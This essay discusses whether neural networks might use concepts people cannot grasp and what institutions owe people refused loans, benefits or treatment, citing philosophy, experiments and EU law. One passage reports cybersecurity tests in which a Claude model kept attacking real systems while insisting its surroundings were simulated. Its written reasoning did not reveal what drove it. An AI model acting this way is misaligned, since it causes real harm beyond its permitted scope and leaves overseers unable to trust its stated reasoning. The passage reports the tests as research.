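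Having many inputs does not prove that a concept must stay unintelligible either. Rao shows that one way of approximating a smoothly changing function, dividing the inputs into small cells and giving one value for each, quickly becomes unmanageable as inputs are added. With ten bands per input, two inputs need 100 cells and twenty need 10²⁰. Some smoothly changing functions can be described without this growth, though Rao presents it as unavoidable. For example, the sum of twenty inputs has an exact description one line long.

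Rao also concludes that no system of regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error. This is a reason not to demand a short, exact explanation of an entire complex model. It is a weaker objection to demanding reasons for individual decisions, because Rao finds that an explanation of how a model behaves around one input can be much simpler than an explanation of the whole model.

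### Too many steps to follow

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", such as the steps that justify its result. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which do too many calculations too quickly for any group of people to examine each one. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) applies the idea to language models, noting that neither users nor engineers can survey the steps behind an answer in real time.

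Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that it is unclear which elements of a simulation are relevant to whether it is opaque. If a climate scientist treats each simulated day as one step, there may be few enough steps to know the result of each, and the simulation is not opaque. If every addition is a step, there are far too many to know, but it is doubtful that each one matters, since scientists often rely on instruments without knowing every detail of how they work.

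Even knowing every step of a computation might not be enough to understand it. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every calculation in a simulation. She may still not grasp how the calculations are connected, or be able to say what would have happened if one had gone differently. Humphreys quotes a related point from the physicist Steven Weinberg, that a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody could recognise turbulence. To find turbulence, a physicist needs a concept that describes the water on a larger scale.

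Humphreys's claim applies to neural networks, because nobody could follow the retinal network's arithmetic in a useful amount of time. But someone can understand a concept without following the arithmetic that implements it. AlphaZero's calculations are as hard to follow as any simulation's, yet the grandmasters seem to have learned some of its concepts. Beisbart proposes treating opacity as a matter of degree that depends on how hard it is for people to know and understand why an outcome arises. On that view, a better explanation can make a system less opaque.

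A later definition by Alvarado and Humphreys, which Beisbart quotes, applies more directly to machine concepts. Under it, a representation is opaque if people cannot scrutinise, interpret and understand the states it describes, or the rules that connect them. This describes what an unintelligible concept would be like, but gives no reason to think any network has one.

### Properties a mind cannot grasp

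The philosopher Colin McGinn argues in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989) that a type of mind can be cognitively closed to a property, meaning that its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of that property. Monkeys, for example, presumably cannot grasp the property of being an electron, even though electrons are real. Human minds are also biological products, so McGinn sees no guarantee that they can grasp every property.

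As McGinn says, this is so far only a possibility. He then argues that consciousness is an actual case. He thinks some natural property of the brain must explain consciousness, but that people cannot find this property through introspection or by studying the brain. This part of the argument does not carry over to machine concepts, because it depends on the gap between having an experience and observing a brain. Researchers study a distinction in a network's activations entirely from the outside, where they can measure and change it.

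McGinn also distinguishes what a mind can perceive from what it can conceive. A mind that could think only about things it had perceived would never form the concept of an atom. People have formed that concept, and they also understand parts of the spectrum they cannot see. So even if ophthalmologists could never see the feature a retinal network uses, they might still understand it.

The main objection to McGinn concerns what he means by "grasp". Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish being unable to produce a true theory of something from being unable to make intuitive sense of that theory. McGinn's evidence is that the relation between mind and brain bewilders people, which shows at most the second inability. They might still be able to state the correct theory, even if it always baffled them.

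This is a good reply for science, but a weaker one for someone who wants an explanation. Researchers might be able to predict and correct a lender's model using a true theory that no human mind could make sense of, but the theory would not help an applicant understand why they were refused. The inability that Vlerick and Boudry consider less serious is therefore still a serious problem for explanation.

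### What the bat can tell us

Bats find their way by listening to the echoes of their calls. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that someone could know many objective facts about a bat and still be unable to imagine what its experience is like. Pierucci and colleagues use this as an analogy for a network that organises its inputs along dimensions people do not have.

Nagel saw some hope of understanding a bat's experience. McGinn notes Nagel's suggestion that people might develop an "objective phenomenology", which would make experiences easier to analyse in physical terms. A common reply to Nagel's bat argument is that people who cannot imagine an experience lack an ability rather than a piece of information.

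The bat analogy concerns a limit on what people can experience, but a person can use a bat's distinctions without sharing its experiences. Sound travels about 3.4 metres in ten milliseconds, so an echo that takes that long to travel to an object and back comes from about 1.7 metres away. Anyone with a microphone and a fast clock can therefore tell whether an object is nearer or farther than 1.7 metres. If having a concept only means being able to use a distinction, they have the bat's concept. Even if a network had experiences that people could never imagine, the analogy does not show that people could not learn its distinctions.

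### Finding a representation without knowing what it means

Besides drawing the philosophical analogy, Pierucci and colleagues propose experiments to look for machine-only concepts, which they call xeno-representations. This requires separating identification from interpretation. Researchers have identified a representation when they can locate it, reproduce the pattern of activity and change it with consistent effects, even if they cannot yet say what it means. Biologists are at about this stage with sperm whale calls. They have described the calls' rhythm, tempo and ornamentation but still do not know what most of them communicate.

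The central test is whether changing the representation changes what the model does:

P(Y | do(Z = z + δ)) ≠ P(Y | do(Z = z))

Here Z is the strength of the representation, Y is an outcome, and "do" means that researchers set the strength themselves instead of waiting for it to vary. Suppose a model refuses 10% of requests. It refuses 30% when researchers strengthen a certain direction in its activations, but 11% when they make equally large changes in random directions. The direction then probably has its own effect, beyond the general disruption any change would cause.

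The researchers should repeat the experiment on new requests and choose the outcome in advance, because a search through many directions and outcomes will turn up some effects by chance. Even a solid result would not establish what the direction represents, which might be danger, rudeness or something people have no word for.

Pierucci and colleagues list three marks of a good candidate for an unintelligible machine concept. First, researchers can find the same structure repeatedly across a defined range of contexts. Second, intervening on the structure shows that it affects the model's computation or behaviour. Third, available interpretation methods give a weak or unstable account of its meaning, even though the structure itself is stable.

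One of their hypothetical examples is a feature that becomes active for a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that does not resolve as expected, and a late branch in a computer program that changes the program's result. The label "broken expectation" seems to fit, and researchers could test it by using it to predict when the feature will be active in new cases. If this label and its rivals all predicted poorly while the feature remained stable and influential, the feature would have the third mark.

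That mark depends heavily on how good the interpretation methods are. Another of their hypothetical features makes words far apart in a text more likely to share a particular letter. Someone looking for a meaningful theme could miss this rule for months, though it is easy to state once noticed. People may also be able to learn a concept from examples when no one has found a label for it, as the grandmasters' progress with AlphaZero's concepts suggests. A candidate with all three marks would therefore be a good example of a concept people do not currently have, but researchers would need further evidence to show that people could never acquire it.

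### No confirmed case

Pierucci and colleagues reported no confirmed xeno-representation in their September 2026 proposal. They invented their examples, including a "latent attractor" and a "xenofold", to show what researchers might find.

The closest Pierucci and colleagues come to a real case is a series of cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic told Claude models that they were in a simulation, although a configuration error had given them access to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that its surroundings were simulated despite substantial evidence that they were real. Making the evidence clearer did not reliably stop its attacks, and Anthropic warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone. Pierucci and colleagues say that this is not evidence of a xeno-representation. The tests show that a readable explanation can fail to identify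 what drives a model's behaviour, but the cause could still be familiar to humans.

The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that none exist, because most searches begin with concepts people already have. Pierucci and colleagues expect that it may be better to look in models trained to cooperate with one another. Training rewards these models for sending messages that are useful to their partners, whether or not people can follow them. In a study they cite by Kottur and colleagues, artificial agents solved a shared task almost perfectly using a communication system that people found hard to interpret.

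An unreadable message may still express a familiar idea. Two programs could use "7" to mean "red square", and an observer would not understand it until someone translated the code. To confirm that such a system uses a machine-only concept, researchers would have to show that the distinction itself would still be hard to understand after they had cracked the code.

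## What can be told to the person the decision is about

People refused a loan, a treatment or a benefit usually cannot wait for researchers to identify a machine-only concept, or spend weeks learning it. What the institution can usefully tell them depends on what they want to do with the information.

Applicants can correct a mistake in their file or work towards a different decision without understanding the concept the AI used. Patients can also choose a treatment without that understanding, because they mainly need to know how often the treatment helps and harms people like them.

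Challenging the reasoning is harder. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, imagines a lender that refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. The model may favour a long history because it indicates responsible borrowing, or only because it correlates with wealth. The applicant can plan to build up a history without knowing which reason applies, but needs to know in order to argue that the rule is unfair.

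### Explanations for acting on decisions and contesting them

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a right to explanations from powerful institutions they cannot realistically avoid. The right rests on their interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to influence an institution's rules, plan around them and hold decision-makers to account. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, similarly objects that opaque algorithms make it harder for people to shape their own lives.

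One of Vredenburgh's examples is Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skill jobs he was qualified for, all of which required a personality test. Every employer rejected him. He had bipolar disorder, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, suspected discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people in Behm's position have no lawyer in the family and would not know the score was worth challenging unless someone explained why employers thought it relevant.

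She asks institutions to explain their general rules, the reasons for them and what people can do to meet them, and to provide free experts to help. She doesn't ask them to reconstruct every decision. In Australia, a government program looked for welfare overpayments by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months and nothing in the other six would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including while they were out of work and claiming benefits. Once people knew the method, they could show that their debt notices were wrong.

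That remedy worked because anyone can understand averaging. If a decision depends on a feature nobody has identified, a free expert has no rule to pass on. Taylor therefore doubts that there can be a general right to such explanations, because they may not exist. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that in most cases the explanation is superfluous, impossible to obtain or not the best way to secure what people want from it.

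Cordasco and Véliz, in a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, object that an explanation must be true and checkable to be useful, and that these requirements conflict with accuracy when decision-makers have to discover the right criteria as they go. They conclude that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to explanation, although legality, fairness or trust may still require an explanation in particular cases.

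### Proper consideration and public justification

*What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that automated systems sometimes lead them to violate these duties. The duties cover both what decision-makers know and how they act on it. On this view, a lender that cannot tell whether its model considered anything relevant about an applicant could wrong that applicant, even if they never ask for an explanation.

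A well-tested score is relevant to a lending decision, but it does not show that the lender has considered the applicant's circumstances. If 40% of people with a certain score default, compared with 5% of all borrowers, the lender has a serious reason for caution. The pneumonia networks that recognised hospitals also produced predictive scores, but recognising a hospital does not involve considering the patient's lungs.

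Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* that institutions owe explanations mainly to the political community, which must be able to check that they use their power properly. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to find out who authorised a system, what data it uses and whether it treats similar people alike. Institutions can answer these questions without knowing the machine's concept. But Lazar also wants to know whether a system relies on features that matter to the decision, which is hard to establish when a feature has not been identified.

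Lazar argues that an official can state the procedure, the evidence and the official rationale for a decision without reporting any private thoughts. Lazar is responding to the common objection that people cannot explain their own decisions either, and often invent reasons afterwards. The argument is a good defence of public scrutiny, but it does not cover what an individual needs to contest a decision. A regulator's approval of a lending system does not help a refused applicant show that their own case was one of its mistakes.

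### What EU law requires

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The firm later gave her information suggesting that her credit standing was very good, and told her only that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting".

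The Court ruled that under the GDPR she could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough, and the complexity of the procedure does not excuse the firm from explaining it. The Austrian court could, however, decide that the firm need only tell her how far the result would have changed with different data. If the firm claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides what she may see.

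The lender with 2,000 equally weighted features could probably comply by telling the applicant which data it used, how many features counted for and against them, and how many they would need to reverse to change the decision. This explanation would be short and true, but it would not give a principal reason.

An institution whose network relies on a feature people cannot see would find it much harder to explain a decision. It could name the photograph it used and describe how developers trained and tested the network. It could not state the principle that led from the photograph to the result, and a counterfactual might be two pictures that look identical. The Court reasoned that people cannot fully use their right to contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. By that standard, a general description of the procedure would fall short. But the case concerned a firm that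 withheld its method, so the judgment does not settle what an institution must do when nobody knows the principle.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision that significantly and adversely affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. The right covers decisions that people make using a system's output as well as fully automated ones. It applies to systems on a list of high-risk uses, which includes assessing creditworthiness and eligibility for public benefits. The list does not include a retinal screening network that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device.

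Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk systems, on which the article depends, so anyone relying on it will need to check the amended timetable. An institution could describe a system's role without knowing the concept behind its output. It could also truthfully give "your score was below our limit" as a main element of the decision, but a court might well find this explanation inadequate.

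### Matching the explanation to what people lack

If people cannot perceive a feature, explaining it to them requires making it visible. Suppose researchers have established that a network responds to how clearly the choroid's vessels show through the retina. A clinic could show the patient their own photograph beside a version with fainter vessels, with the network's score under each. If the original scores 0.8, the altered version scores 0.6, and the network flags anything above 0.5, the caption should explain that the clearer vessels raised the score but did not decide the result alone.

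When people can see everything relevant but have no word for it, examples can replace a definition. The clinic might show the patient several photographs that the network flagged and several that it did not. It should pick them at random, because hand-picked examples could suggest a pattern the network doesn't use. It should also check that other patients who have seen the examples can sort new photographs. This check is needed because people who took the lessons on telling men's retinas from women's still gave many wrong answers afterwards, even though researchers could describe the differences.

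When a judgment has too many parts to list, the explanation should group them and give each group's share of the result. Suppose a loan applicant falls 2.0 points short of approval, and their repayment record, a group the lender defined in advance, accounts for 1.2 of those points. The lender can tell the applicant that this record accounts for 60% of the shortfall and that the rest comes from many small features, none of which matters much alone. If the lender didn't mention the small features, the repayment record would look like the whole reason.

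There may be concepts that nobody can learn. If a decision relies on one, the institution can disclose only the system's purpose, inputs and error rates, and how to challenge the result. The same is true if the concept is learnable but researchers have not found it yet, which is likely to be far more common.

### Two versions of a screening letter

Imagine a clinic whose network looks for signs of kidney disease in retinal photographs. No specialist can see what it responds to. Of every 1,000 people screened, 25 have the disease. The network flags 100 people, of whom 20 have it, and misses the other five. One version of the clinic's letter might read:

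> Our AI system has found changes in the blood vessels of your eye that are a sign of kidney disease. The enclosed heat map shows the affected area. The system is more than 91% accurate. Please book an appointment.

The accuracy figure is correct, since the network gives the right result for 915 of the 1,000 people. But a patient could easily conclude that they have a 91% chance of kidney disease, when the real figure is 20%. A program that never flagged anyone would be 97.5% accurate. The statement about blood vessels is worse, because nobody has found any changes in them. The heat map shows only which parts of the image the network was sensitive to.

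A better version would be:

> A computer program has flagged the photograph of your eye for a follow-up test for kidney disease. About 20 in every 100 people it flags have the disease, and about 80 do not. We do not know what feature of your photograph led to this result, and our specialists cannot see that feature. The program used only the photograph, not your medical records. A blood and urine test will give a much more reliable answer. You can ask us for a new photograph or speak to a doctor first, and you may decline the test. The program also misses some people with kidney disease, so please see your doctor about any symptoms even if a later photograph is not flagged.

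This letter contains no reason for the flag, but the patient can decide what to do next. They also haven't been given a false explanation that they might repeat to their family or another doctor.

### What people understand from explanations

Experiments suggest that an explanation can look clear without helping people understand a system. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, reviews studies in which people saw which features had mattered most to a system, or what would have changed its output. The explanations generally did not help them predict what the system would do with new inputs, and improved their decisions little or not at all. Buijsman concludes that these explanations failed to make the systems understandable, not that understanding is useless.

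Explanations have helped people more when they made an answer easier to check. Buijsman cites studies by Vasconcelos et al. (2023) and de Jong et al. (2025) in which explanations designed for the task reduced people's overreliance on AI and improved their results. In a study by Spatola (2024), people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. Those given only answers relied on the chatbot more, even after its answers became less accurate.

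Most of this evidence predates 2025, and it mainly concerns people using a system's advice rather than people affected by its decisions. A patient reading a worrying letter at home may respond differently from a paid participant solving puzzles. The clinic could test its two letters by asking readers how likely they think they are to have kidney disease and what they think the program detected. If many readers of the first letter answered "91%" and "damaged blood vessels", that letter would have failed, even if they found it clear and reassuringly specific.

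### The dispute in medicine

Doctors and ethicists disagree about whether patients need more than such a letter. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. One camp puts tested accuracy first, as London does, while the other follows the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who would add explainability to medicine's established ethical principles.

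London compares these networks to drugs that nobody can fully explain. One reply is that a doctor who prescribes lithium, a mood stabiliser, at least knows which facts about the patient led to the decision. Networks can also fail in new places for ordinary reasons. One that outperformed ophthalmologists during development could not grade many photographs from a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor.

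Blackman and Veerapen are persuaded by the case against letting opaque systems act alone, but not by the case against all opaque tools. They criticize many authors for assuming that using a system means using nothing else. A doctor can also compare the patient with the people in the training data and order other tests. Patients already make choices about idiopathic conditions, which have no known cause.

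Lazar thinks medicine is unusual because researchers can measure a system's accuracy in trials, and patients often have good reason to trust doctors who share their interests. A lender's interests can conflict with an applicant's, so the applicant would have less reason than a patient to accept the result, even if the refusal letter were as frank as the clinic's.

### From "no reason" to "no delegation"

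Some conclude that an institution must not let a system decide if the institution can give no reason for the system's judgment. Vredenburgh accepts this for high-stakes decisions that impose harms or distribute entitlements, if people cannot learn how to comply with the rules. For high-stakes benefits, she would allow more abstract explanations. Lazar treats legitimacy as a matter of degree and accepts that an extremely valuable goal can outweigh it.

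Opponents reply that refusing to use a more accurate system also harms people. Karlan and Kugelberg see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar policies based on social or natural science. Taylor would judge opaque systems by their outcomes, such as whether they consistently favour the rich, but admits it is unclear how well this would protect individual autonomy.

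A less accurate system can have better outcomes if people can use its explanations to get mistakes corrected. Suppose 1,000 applicants would repay a loan. An opaque model wrongly refuses 50 of them, and none can successfully challenge the refusal. A simpler model wrongly refuses 80 but gives them the real reasons. If 40 of the 80 use those reasons to get the mistake corrected, 40 remain wrongly refused, fewer than with the opaque model. If only 20 succeed, 60 remain and the opaque model does better. Which model is better therefore depends partly on how many people can use an explanation, which institutions could measure.

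Having a person approve each result is not a dependable compromise. Buijsman describes an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those working alone were right 55.5% of the time. Others could revise their answers after seeing those of a system that was 86% accurate, but they were right only 53.9% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when it differed from the system's. In Dell'Acqua's study of 181 recruiters, those with a more accurate system put in less effort and made worse choices than those with a less accurate one.

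Buijsman therefore recommends avoiding systems whose output is nearly the decision itself. Institutions could still use opaque systems in supporting roles, as long as a person can explain the final decision without referring to the system's output. The kidney clinic roughly fits this description, because the network selects people for a test and a doctor makes the diagnosis from the results. But selecting people is also a decision, and the five people the network misses get no test and no letter, so they don't know there is a decision to question.

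Whether an institution may delegate a decision thus depends on what it owes the person and whether it can give a reason. The case for a ban on delegation is clearest for punishment, because people must have had a fair chance to follow the rules. It is weakest for an invitation to a blood test, since the test soon provides better evidence than the AI's flag. Refusing a loan or a benefit is a harder case, because the loss can be lasting and no later test can show that the applicant would have repaid. The case against delegating these refusals is strong if a slightly less accurate system can give real reasons, but much weaker if the only alternative is an official who makes more mistakes and invents the reasons afterwards.
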